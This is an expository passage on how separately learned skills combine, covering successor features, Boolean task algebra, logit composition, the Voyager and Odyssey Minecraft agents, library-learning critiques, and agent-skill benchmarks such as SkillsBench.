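The robot chooses again at every step, so it may follow the bread policy for a while and then switch to the milk policy. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that this rule works with any way of estimating the values. Successor features make the estimates quick to compute.

Successor features also make the skills less independent. Those of the bread policy have to include milk, so whoever trains the bread skill must record how much milk it collects, even though the bread reward ignores milk. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) showed that the training tasks' own rewards can serve as the features. Each skill then needs a value estimate for every other skill's reward. Developers can still train each skill on its own reward,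 but they have to agree on the full list of rewards beforehand.

In one of the original experiments, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach four targets, and it also got better at reaching eight others it had never trained on. This depended on the arm's list of features, which were the distances to all 12 targets. While it trained on the four, it was also learning to predict its distance to the other eight.

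### Why the result is never worse than the best stored policy

The combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy, from every state, if the value estimates are exact. Suppose the robot takes the highest-valued action now and then follows the policy that gave this value. It will collect at least as much reward as the best stored policy would from the same state. If it chooses again at the next step, it can still keep the same policy, so it switches only for something at least as good. The combined policy chooses again at every step, and the same argument applies each time.

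*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) compares this rule with an ideal router, which picks the best stored policy for the task at the start and keeps to it. The combined policy is always at least as good, and it can be better when different policies are best in different places.

When the value estimates may be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 could reduce the guaranteed reward by up to 2 units. The error limit also has to hold in every state, which is demanding for separately trained skills. The bread policy's estimates may be poor in streets that only the milk policy visits. If they are too high there, the robot will follow the bread policy from a state it can't handle. This is a hand-off failure caused by an error in the value estimates.

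In practice, the method can give a large advantage. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues tested it in four connected rooms where an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks in all. The method's average return was more than double that of another method for reusing old policies, which got about double the return of learning each task from scratch.

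### Why it can still be far from optimal

Doing as well as the best stored policy is a low bar if none of the stored policies suits the new task. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues also limit the loss compared with the best possible policy:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

The possible loss grows with the distance between the new task's weights and those of the most similar task already solved, the size of the largest feature vector (φ_max), and the estimation error.

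An invented example shows how the method can miss the best plan. A bakery and a dairy are each two moves from the robot, and a supermarket that sells both products is five moves away, all in different directions. The trip ends at the first shop the robot reaches, and γ is 0.9. Going to the bakery or the dairy is worth 0.9, because the reward arrives on the second move and is discounted once. Going to the supermarket is worth 2 × 0.9⁴, or 1.31, because both rewards arrive on the fifth move.

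Neither stored policy sends the robot to the supermarket, because bread and milk are each available sooner elsewhere. The bread policy's estimate for one step towards the supermarket is 0.73, based on the robot then turning back and reaching the bakery on the fourth move. The milk policy gives the same figure. The robot therefore goes to the bakery or the dairy and gets 0.9 instead of the 1.31 it would get at the supermarket. Even with exact estimates, the bound on the loss is 20 × √2 × 1, or about 28, on a task where no trip can earn more than 2. The bound is informative only when the new task is very close to an old one.

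Alegre and colleagues prove that the combined policy is optimal for every weighting of the features if the library is a *convex coverage set*, meaning it contains an optimal policy for each weighting. In the shopping example, someone would have to add a policy that goes to the supermarket. The proof works because the best policy for the new task is already in the library, so it guarantees that the robot will find the right skill, but not that it can build a new one.

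An incomplete library can still perform better than this proof guarantees. In one of Alegre and colleagues' experiments, a submarine on a grid trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Combining three trained policies reproduced every policy in the complete set. To help choose which skill to train next, their algorithm checks the weightings where the best stored policy changes, because the largest gap between the library and the optimum always lies at one of these points.

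### Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not"

A weighted sum is a poor way to ask for a blue square, because an agent rewarded separately for blueness and squareness gets half the reward for a blue circle. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, proved that skills can combine by the rules of logic instead. Each task is to reach one of a fixed set of goal states, where the episode ends. The assumptions are strict:

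- All tasks share the same states, actions and effects of actions.
- Each action has a certain outcome, with no randomness.
- The rewards of different tasks differ only at the goals.
- For the full set of logical laws, a goal has only two possible rewards, one if the task wants it and one if it doesn't.

An ordinary value function isn't enough for this, because it gives the value of heading for the best goal and nothing about the others. The agent therefore learns an *extended value function* Q̄(s, g, a), the best total reward it can get by taking action a in state s if it must finish at goal g. Finishing at any other goal brings a heavy penalty. To act, the agent picks the goal and action with the highest value. New tasks follow from old ones by three rules:

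- A or B: max(Q̄_A, Q̄_B)
- A and B: min(Q̄_A, Q̄_B)
- not A: Q̄_all + Q̄_none − Q̄_A

Q̄_all belongs to the task in which the agent wants every goal, and Q̄_none to the task in which it wants none.

### A worked example

An agent starts in the top row of this grid and can move up, down, left or right:

| beige square | | start | blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | | |
| | | purple circle | blue square |

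Each move costs 0.1. Picking up an object ends the episode, with a reward of 2 if the task wants the object and −0.1 if it doesn't. The blue square is three moves away, so from the start it is worth 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 when wanted and −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 when unwanted. The other values follow in the same way:

| Task | Blue circle | Beige square | Blue square | Purple circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a blue object | 1.9 | −0.3 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
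| Reach a square | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Blue or square (maximum) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Blue and square (minimum) | −0.2 | −0.3 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Not blue | −0.2 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 1.8 |

The agent learns the first two rows and computes the rest, given the values for wanting all the objects and for wanting none. In the "and" row, only the blue square has a positive value, so the agent goes there. For "not blue", the purple circle's value is 1.8 + (−0.3) − (−0.3) = 1.8.

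Ordinary value functions would have kept only the highest number in each of the first two rows, 1.9 for blue objects and 1.8 for squares, neither of which gives any information about the blue square. Some earlier methods approximated "and" by averaging the rewards of the two tasks. Here, averaging would still lead the agent to the blue square, but the blue circle would be worth 0.85. If the blue square were 12 or more moves away, the agent would take the circle.

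### What the base skills contribute

Nangue Tasse and colleagues emphasise that the algebra lets an agent with K base tasks solve up to 2^(2^K) tasks, so two base tasks are enough for 16. They demonstrated this in a grid of four rooms, and then in a video game in which the agent saw only images. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, it could collect blue squares with no further training.

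A later result makes these numbers less impressive. Each column in the table above contains only two different values, one for tasks where the object is wanted and one for tasks where it isn't. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that this is always true when the algebra's assumptions hold and there are two possible goal rewards. However many goals there are, an agent needs only two value functions, one for the task where every goal is wanted and one for the task where none is. To combine tasks, it works out which goals are wanted, then copies each goal's values from the corresponding function. In their experiments, learning additional base tasks did not improve final performance.

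The 16 tasks are therefore the 16 possible subsets of four goals. The agent learned the route to every goal during training, including the blue square, and the logical rules select which goals count, so nobody has to train 16 policies. But reaching the blue square isn't a composed task in the full sense, because both base skills had already learned how to get there.

The proof also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample for random outcomes, which is easiest to see with two goals, A and B, each worth 1 if wanted. One action leads to A with a penalty of 0.5, another leads to B with the same penalty, and a third leads to A or B at random with a penalty of only 0.125. If the agent wants A or B, the third action is best, with a value of 0.875. But the extended value function for A assigns a low value to ending at B, and the one for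 B assigns a low value to ending at A. The random action scores poorly under both, so the combined policy chooses an action worth only 0.5. In the general version, every possible set of wanted goals has a different best action. With 16 goals there are 65,535 such sets, so no small library can cover them all.

Small amounts of randomness do much less damage. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the agent slip in a random direction on some moves, and the combined policies stayed optimal or very close to it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof raised the chance of slipping to 50% and found that performance fell further below the optimum as slips became more common.

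### Why the algebra cannot express order

Suppose the agent in the grid should pick up the blue circle and then the beige square. The nearest expression in the algebra is "reach the blue circle and reach the beige square". No single object is both, so the minimum gives −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.3 across the four objects. The agent picks up the blue circle, because that ends the episode with the smallest penalty, and never goes to the square. Putting the square first gives the same numbers, because the minimum of two values doesn't depend on their order.

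The algebra describes acceptable ways for an episode to end, but a task whose steps must happen in order also needs a memory of what has already happened. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe a later system, Skill Machines, that adds this memory through a separate controller, which runs one combined skill until that skill's condition is met and then starts the next.

The result is again a chain of skills, which may be inefficient even if every skill is optimal and every hand-off succeeds. Suppose the task is to pick up any square and then the purple circle, and the episode now continues after the first pickup. The best policy for reaching a square goes to the beige one, which is two moves away, and the purple circle is then four moves further. Going to the blue square first takes three moves, and the circle is then one move away. The chain takes six moves instead of four because the first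 skill was trained without regard to the second.

### Adding up the predictions of language models

Language models have a parallel result. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, combine specialists through the probabilities they assign to the next token. For every possible token, the method takes the base model's log-probability and adds the change made by each specialist:

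log p = log p_base + (log p₁ − log p_base) + (log p₂ − log p_base) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Task arithmetic applies the same formula to weights, but here the models stay separate and all of them run for every token.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the combination is correct if at most one specialist differs from the base model at any point in the text. Where only one specialist differs, the other's change is zero, so the formula gives the differing specialist's prediction, and where neither differs, it gives the base model's. The point at which a specialist takes over may depend on the text so far. In their example, a trigonometric proof, the base model does the algebra and each specialist has learned one identity. The method works if no step could use both identities.

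They tested the rule on small models that rewrite strings of letters. The base model copied its input, one specialist changed every A to K, and the other changed every M to B. The combined model made both changes correctly in all the new strings tested. Order is a problem here too, however, because both specialists work from the original string. If the second specialist had changed K to B, an A in the input would have come out as K rather than B.

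A further theorem covers skills that overlap in the text but can be separated by a change of variables, as two writing styles might be. This guarantee is weaker for a language model that writes one token at a time, because the proof multiplies the probabilities of whole texts, while the model also rescales its probabilities at every step. The two methods give the same result when no rescaling is needed, as when the skills don't overlap, but can differ otherwise.

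When specialists have learned some of the same things, the formula can also double-count what they share. Suppose the base model gives the correct token a probability of 50% and two specialists have each learned to give it 90%. The combined model gives it almost 99%. If both specialists have learned the same mistake, the combined model is likewise more confident in that mistake than either specialist.

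Kumar and colleagues also combined mathematics and coding specialists made from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google:

| Benchmark | Base | Mathematics specialist | Coding specialist | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.2 | 50.2 | 3.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 16.3 | 25.5 | 16.7 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 3.7 | 13.4 | 24.4 | 30.5 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 38.1 | 39.4 |

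The recovery rate across the four benchmarks is 96%, and the combined model beats both specialists on coding. But the theorem doesn't explain that success. If its conditions had held, the combined model would have matched the coding specialist on coding and the mathematics specialist on mathematics. The mathematics specialist alone raised the HumanEval+ score from 3.7 to 13.4, so it also changes the base model's behaviour on code. The benchmarks measure only whether the combined model retains each specialist's skill.

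With more than two specialists, performance dropped sharply. The combined model often wrote what looked like a complete program, followed by gibberish. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the specialists gave conflicting probabilities for stopping. For example, if the base model gives stopping a probability of 50% and two specialists give it 90% and 10%, the combined model still gives it 50%. Stopping is hard to assign to just one specialist because every specialist has to do it.

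### Checking a real task against the assumptions

The theorem may not apply when one skill changes the conditions under which another has to work, so this is the first thing to check. For example, a robot carrying a full tray takes longer to stop, so successor features learned with empty hands will be wrong. Including the load in the state description makes the theorem apply again, but only if every skill has accurate estimates for loaded states. A skill trained alone may lack them because its training may never have included a load.

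Order and timing can also be included in the state, but this makes the state larger. In the four-room environment used by Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, the state had to record which of 12 objects the agent had already collected. That alone gives 2¹², or 4,096, combinations for each position in the rooms. A task with deadlines, or with steps that must not happen too early, needs still more memory, and every skill must be trained to use it.

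Many real tasks also give a reward only when several skills all succeed. A customer may want bread and milk for a recipe and have no use for either alone. No weights on "bought bread" and "bought milk" can express this, because they would also reward buying just one item. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues extended the bound on the loss to such rewards by adding the largest gap between the true reward and the closest weighted sum, again multiplied by 2/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.1 allows a loss of 20. A designer can add a feature for completing the pair, but must then foresee the combination and train every skill to predict it.

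## Skills stored as code or written instructions

A skill can also be a piece of text, either a program or a set of written instructions. A general-purpose language model reads the text when a task needs it and works out how to combine it with other skills. Adding a skill doesn't change the model's weights, and anyone can read, correct or delete a skill without changing the others. But because the model does the combining, success on a composed task depends on both the model and the skill library, and a raw score doesn't separate their contributions.

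### How Voyager builds its library

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, described an agent that writes its own skills for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. The game has no fixed goal, but better tools need better materials. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron and an iron one to mine diamonds. Voyager relied on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and never changed its weights. It works in a loop:

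1. GPT-4 proposes the next task. Its prompt lists the agent's inventory, its surroundings and the tasks it has completed or failed, and asks for something new that isn't too hard.
2. The system searches the library and copies the five most relevant skills into a new prompt.
3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. The prompt asks for a reusable function that checks for the items it needs instead of assuming that the agent has them.
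4. The game runs the function and returns error messages and progress reports, such as a note that seven iron ingots are missing.
5. A second copy of GPT-4 judges from the inventory and other game data whether the task succeeded. If it failed, this copy suggests a correction, and steps 2 to 5 repeat, for up to four rounds in all.
6. If the task succeeded, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a short description of the function, and the system stores the function under that description. Otherwise the agent moves on to another task.

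GPT-3.5 first writes a general suggestion for solving the task, and the system then searches for skills whose descriptions are close in meaning to that suggestion. In 309 test searches, the right skill was among the top five results 96.5% of the time.

The check in step 5 limits which skills the library can hold. Voyager receives no images of the game, so its prompt rules out building, planting and trading tasks, which are hard to confirm from a list of items. The library therefore contains mostly skills for gathering, crafting and fighting.

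### A skill that calls another skill

One stored function, smeltFiveRawIron, first checks the inventory for a furnace. If there isn't one, it calls craftFurnace, a skill Voyager had already stored. It then finds a free space beside the agent, places the furnace there, and smelts five pieces of raw iron, using coal as fuel. For placing and smelting, it calls two functions that the researchers wrote.

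This function checks for the furnace but not for the iron or the coal. It passed its test because the agent was carrying both. If another skill called it with no coal in the inventory, it would fail at the hand-off, as the household robots did.

Another stored skill, craftWoodenPlanks, has a bug of this kind. It works only if the agent already has a log. Otherwise, the function mines one but then fails because it uses an inventory check from before the mining to determine which planks to make. A single successful run is thus weak evidence about which starting states a skill works from. A programmer can find the missing check by reading the function, which is an advantage of stored code over a neural network.

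### What the library added in Minecraft

Wang, Xie and colleagues compared Voyager with three general-purpose agent designs, which they adapted to Minecraft. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other designs. It made wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into subgoals and works through them. The other two designs never made a tool.

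Most of this advantage remained when Wang, Xie and colleagues removed the library. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds before each system first made a tool of each kind, over three runs:

| System | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

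Without its library, Voyager still made wooden tools 13 times faster than AutoGPT. The library seems to have helped from iron tools onwards, which makes sense because stored skills save more work when a task has more steps. But there were only three runs, and the difference between the two iron results is within the normal variation between runs. The number of items found is better evidence that the library helped, since it levelled off late in the runs without one.

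Other parts of Voyager mattered at least as much. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items it found by 93%, and removing the success check cut it by 73%. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5.

Another experiment comes closer to testing composed tasks. Wang, Xie and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and asked it to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. A compass, for example, takes iron and redstone, so the agent has to combine mining, smelting and crafting in a new way. Each system had three attempts at each task, with up to 50 rounds of prompting per attempt.

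| System | Successes in 12 attempts | Average rounds, by task |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 | – |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 4 | 30 to 39 |
| Voyager without its library | 11 | 26 to 36 |
| Voyager | 12 | 18 to 21 |

Voyager's skill library cut the number of rounds by about a third. It also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, so the stored skills were useful outside the system that wrote them. However, AutoGPT with the library did much worse than Voyager without it. The loop of writing, running and checking code contributed more than the saved skills, and GPT-4 could solve nearly all of these composed tasks from scratch.

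### The parts that Voyager did not learn

Voyager's stored skills all build on eight control functions that Wang, Xie and colleagues wrote by hand. These functions explore until a condition is met, mine a block, craft, place or smelt an item, kill a creature, and move items into or out of a chest. An existing software package, Mineflayer, finds paths and controls the agent's movements. For this reason, the researchers did not compare Voyager directly with agents that play from screen images.

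In Voyager, GPT-4 wrote new skills with earlier ones in its prompt, so the skills were not independent of one another. GPT-4 had also learned a great deal about Minecraft in pretraining. Voyager is good evidence that a capable model works faster with a library of its own tested code, but it started with a model that could already combine skills.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ODYSSEY*, built a fixed library of 40 basic and 183 compositional skills for Minecraft and tested several language models with it. A compositional skill calls the other skills it needs. For example, if the agent has no iron pickaxe, mineDiamond calls craftIronPickaxe, which obtains any missing materials. This code obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of 120 runs, and within fifteen minutes in all of them. The skills combined reliably, but only because programmers had already written the order of steps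 into them.

Other tasks in *Odyssey* need combinations that no single skill contains, so a language model has to choose and order the skills. Five models attempted eight farming, cooking and gathering tasks, five times each:

| Model choosing the skills | Successes in 40 attempts |
|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | 5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 11 |
| MineMA-8B | 24 |
| MineMA-70B | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 36 |

The two MineMA models are versions of Meta's LLaMA-3 that Liu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned on 390,000 questions and answers about Minecraft. The numbers in the names are model sizes in billions of weights. With the same skill library, success rates ranged from 13% to 90% depending on which model chose the skills. Model size and knowledge of the game both seem to have helped.

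When Liu, Li and colleagues removed the library, the 8-billion-weight model could hardly write any code that ran. Unlike GPT-4, the small model needed the library to act in the game at all. Even with the library, it struggled to make larger plans. In fights that required it to decide which weapons and armour to make, the fine-tuned small model won 58 of 64 against single monsters but 9 of 24 against groups of two or three. Groups are also harder to beat, so poor planning may explain only part of the drop.

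### Counting how often mathematical skills are reused

A system's scores can rise as its skill library grows without the library causing the improvement. The developers of two library-learning systems had reported higher accuracy in mathematics. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) looked for direct evidence of the library's role by counting how often each system used a stored skill in more than one solution.

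The first system, LEGO-Prover, turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. It stores lemmas, which are small proved results, in a library for later proofs to use. One part of the system attempts the problems, and another proves requested lemmas and rewrites old ones to make them more useful. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched the published logs of solved problems to see whether each solution contained the lemmas retrieved from the library, first word for word and then by name alone.

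LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them, about 6%, appeared in the prompts that led to a solution. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. A search by name, which allows for small edits, found six lemmas used twice.

The second system, TroVE, writes Python functions to solve word problems. For each problem it generates 15 programs and takes the most common answer. Five programs don't use the library, five create a new function and five import a stored one. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran TroVE again on 3,201 test questions and found just 15 learned functions in its final libraries. Correct solutions reused only two of these. One solution reused a function that tests whether a number is a perfect square, and two reused a function that tests whether a number is prime.

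### What produced the gains instead

TroVE's results are probably due to its having 15 chances to answer each question. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues switched off the importing of stored functions but still generated 15 programs per question. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, with statistically significant increases in two, and fell slightly in geometry. In number theory, for example, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

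In one test of LEGO-Prover, each problem had its own database, so no lemma could pass from one problem to another. The system solved only one problem fewer than with a shared database. But the test used 12 problems and was run only twice, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from sharing lemmas.

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) is a larger follow-up study of LEGO-Prover using three newer language models. The models used the library. Of 273 solved proofs, 67 contained the name of a retrieved lemma and 19 contained the whole lemma word for word. But no lemma appeared word for word in the solutions to two different problems. One lemma's name appeared in the solutions to two problems, but in a faulty step that the system's repair rules then replaced. LEGO-Prover wrote steps that helped with the current problem but were of little use for others.

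LEGO-Prover's developers anticipated part of this objection in the original paper, where they wrote that many skills cannot be reused directly but are very helpful as reference examples. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested this by measuring what share of a lemma's words they would have to delete or change to match part of a solution. Retrieved lemmas resembled individual solutions more closely than unretrieved lemmas did, so by this measure they did influence those solutions. But they were no more likely than unretrieved lemmas to resemble two solutions. Because the measure compares wording, it would miss a lemma whose idea the model used but expressed quite differently.

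They also compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that prompts a model to write the formal proof directly. One LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 times as much computing as one attempt by the simpler method, or 14 times with the o3-mini model. These are the shares of problems solved:

| Model and test problems | Simple prompting | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computing |
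|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, full test set | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% of the set | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% of the set | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% of the set | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover was ahead when both methods got the same number of attempts but lost its lead when both got the same amount of computing. The last two rows are rough because a tenth of the test set is about 24 problems, so a single problem changes the score by about four points. The full test set gives a clearer result, and LEGO-Prover was behind on it even before the adjustment for computing. A library might need time to become useful, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also gave simple prompting enough attempts to match LEGO-Prover's full budget with the two GPT-4o models. Simple prompting still did as well or better.

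These results count against the two systems but leave open whether language models can build a useful library when the tasks suit one. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked through TroVE's test questions and suspected that the questions were too varied for a shared library to help, and that Python's standard packages already covered what they had in common. In Minecraft, by contrast, almost every tool requires the same wood, stone and iron. This overlap probably explains why Voyager's library saved work while LEGO-Prover's did not.

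### Agent skills

Since late 2025, stored skills have become a common way to extend commercial AI agents. An *agent skill* is a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. The file opens with a name and a one-line description. The agent reads these first, and reads the rest only if the skill seems relevant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the format, and other companies' agents can use it.

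*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2 million such skills in public and partner collections. Most are short, with a median instruction file of about 1,200 tokens. Of the skills that could be downloaded, 60% consisted only of an instruction file.

Li and colleagues assembled 87 professional tasks, such as analysing financial filings or scheduling a factory, to measure whether skills help. Each task comes with skills that people selected and reviewed, and a program checks the result. The latest version of the benchmark covers 18 configurations, each pairing a language model with a *harness*, the software that lets the model run commands and open files. Every configuration attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without.

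The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every configuration improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The largest gains were on tasks that depended on a procedure the model didn't know. No model could complete an analysis of hedge funds' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission without help. With a skill that explained where to find the filings, how to read them and how to compare quarters, the pass rate was 68.5%. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering, which models know well, to 51.9 points in healthcare.

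The gain also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Anthropic's harness but 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source one, although it started from nearly the same score in both. Li and colleagues found that some harnesses reliably retrieve and use skills, while in others the agent acknowledges a skill but then doesn't use it.

Stronger models may benefit somewhat less from skills. The six configurations with the best scores without skills gained an average of 13.4 points, compared with 18.2 for the other twelve. The pattern is inconsistent, since GPT-5.5 had the highest scores without skills and still gained 15.8 points in one harness and 19.7 in another. Developers have since released stronger models, which could gain less from the same skills.

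The skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills to find out why. Sometimes a skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, or replaced a better approach the agent would have taken without it. In other cases it required a tool that the agent couldn't debug. The researchers recommend stating in each skill when it applies and including a simpler fallback method.

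For composition, the most relevant result is how the gain varied with the number of skills supplied:

| Skills supplied with the task | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 32.2% | 50.2% | 18.0 |
| 2 or 3 | 43 | 34.4% | 53.4% | 19.0 |
| 4 or more | 21 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 |

Agents gained about as much from two or three skills as from one, but considerably less from four or more. Extra skills might distract the agent or give conflicting advice. But the tasks also differed, and those with many skills may be harder in ways that no instructions would fix. A direct test would give agents the same task with each skill alone and then with all of them together. Li and colleagues leave this kind of question to future work, including whether the effect of several skills can be predicted from their separate effects.

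### Skills that models write for themselves

People had to select and check the reviewed skills in SkillsBench. If models could write equally good ones, an agent could extend its own abilities without that help. In the February 2026 version of the benchmark, Li and colleagues told models to write down relevant procedures before starting each task. The pass rate, averaged over five configurations, was 1.3 percentage points lower than with no skills. The models often wrote vague advice, such as naming a data-processing package without explaining how to use it, or didn't recognise that they needed specialist knowledge.

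The later version separated the writing from the solving. One session inspected the task and wrote skills for it, under instructions not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with those skills. The results were worse:

| Model | No skills | Self-written skills | Reviewed skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

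These drops of 8 to 12 points may reflect problems with the experimental setup as well as bad advice in the skills the models wrote for themselves. For a task on measuring vital signs by radar, one model replaced the several checks in the reviewed skill with a single script whose limits were too loose to catch its own implausible output. But in 10 of the 12 GPT-5.5 and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the second session never opened or mentioned the new skills, so their content can't have affected the result. In the Claude experiments, both sessions shared one trial, and writing the skills could use up the effort needed for the task itself.

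The clearest success, on a task about repairing a web page, was misleading because the skill contained the answers to that task. The skill written in the first session listed the exact components at fault and every element that the checking program would inspect. The second session then passed, but the skill would have been no use for any other task.

Voyager's self-written skills did help, and two differences from SkillsBench might explain why. Voyager ran each function and checked the result before storing it, while the first session in SkillsBench was told not to solve the task. Voyager also reused its skills in later tasks, where the benefits can accumulate. In SkillsBench, a model writes skills for the task it is about to attempt, so it has nothing to reuse. The poor SkillsBench results are evidence against storing untested instructions, but they are much weaker evidence about what an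 agent could build up over hundreds of related tasks if it tested each skill first.

### Finding the right skill in a large collection

In SkillsBench, the agent starts with a few skills that fit the task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that some fit too well. One task asks the agent to identify days of flooding at river-monitoring stations. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the web address of the flood thresholds and supply code for counting flood days. Together they come close to a solution. SkillsBench forbids task-specific file names, values and command sequences in skills, and automatically checks for leaks. But a skill can obey all of these rules and still suit one task much better than any other.

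To see how much this matters, Liu, Ji and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and ran 84 of the tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate | Gain over no skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed skills, with orders to read them all | 55.4% | 20.0 |
| Reviewed skills, agent decides what to read | 51.2% | 15.8 |
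| Reviewed skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% | 8.1 |
| Agent searches a collection that includes the reviewed skills | 40.1% | 4.7 |
| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| No skills | 35.4% | – |

Adding a few irrelevant skills, which brought the total to five, halved the gain. The agent opened all the reviewed skills in 49% of runs when no others were available, and in 31% when the irrelevant ones were included. It chooses skills largely by their names and one-line descriptions, so a good skill with a poor description may never be used.

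Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, gained 17 and 11 points respectively from the reviewed skills when they could choose which to read. When they had to search a collection without those skills, both did slightly worse than with no skills, because irrelevant instructions misled them. Reading more skills did not guarantee success. Kimi opened skills more often than Claude did, but its pass rate hardly changed when it was told to read them all.

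Finding the right skills was also difficult. A single search using the task description found 47.0% of the reviewed skills among its top five results. Letting Claude write several queries, inspect the results and search again raised this to 65.5%. Voyager's 96.5% came from a far smaller library, in which one system had written all the skills and descriptions for a single game. High retrieval accuracy in a small library is therefore weak evidence of how well the same method will work after the library grows.

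Liu, Ji and colleagues recovered much of the loss by letting the agent explore the task and adapt the retrieved skills to it before starting. This worked when the retrieved skills were reasonably relevant, but helped less when the collection held nothing suitable. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with no skills supplied, searching and rewriting raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 65.5%. General-purpose skills can therefore help with tasks their authors never saw. But exploring and rewriting take extra computing on every task, so this gain still needs to be tested against a baseline given equal computing, as in the comparison that eliminated LEGO-Prover's lead.

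### Checks for someone building a library

Reuse is the easiest thing to measure. For stored code, a builder can record which functions each successful solution calls and count how many different tasks each function has helped to solve. For written instructions, the log should record which files the agent opened, although opening a file doesn't prove that it helped. Counting uses instead of tasks can overstate reuse. LEGO-Prover, for example, often used a stored lemma, but only in the problem it had written that lemma for.

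A second check is to remove the library and change nothing else. The agent should keep the same number of attempts and the same amount of computation, including what the full system uses to write and search for skills. If the scores stay the same, the library isn't contributing, however sensible its contents look. A more specific test keeps the library but empties it between tasks, which shows whether anything useful carries over from one task to the next.

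Evaluators should also test the agent with the kind of library it will have in practice. They should add irrelevant skills, including some that look relevant, and then remove the skills that fit the test tasks best. They should also run each stored function from different starting conditions, such as an empty inventory, a missing file or a half-finished job, which would expose mistakes like the one in craftWoodenPlanks.

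Showing whether skills compose takes a separate test, with tasks that require two stored skills. The builder runs each task four times: with neither skill, with each one alone, and with both. If an agent passes 10% of the tasks with neither skill, 15% with only the first, 20% with only the second and 60% with both, it is combining them. If it passes only 22% with both, it either can't combine them or is failing at something that neither skill covers. A person can tell these apart by writing a third skill that explains how to join the two. If the pass rate then rises to 60%, the original skills were adequate and the agent didn't know how to connect them. Programmers supplied that knowledge in Odyssey, and GPT-4 supplied most of it in Voyager.

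## Adding together the weights of separately trained models

*Model merging* combines the skills of separately trained specialist models in one network by doing arithmetic on their weights, with little or no further training. By contrast, an agent that reads skills from files keeps each skill separate until a task requires it. The merged network is no larger than a single specialist and takes no more compute to run. Cohere, a company that makes language models for businesses, used merging to build its Command A model.

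### Task vectors

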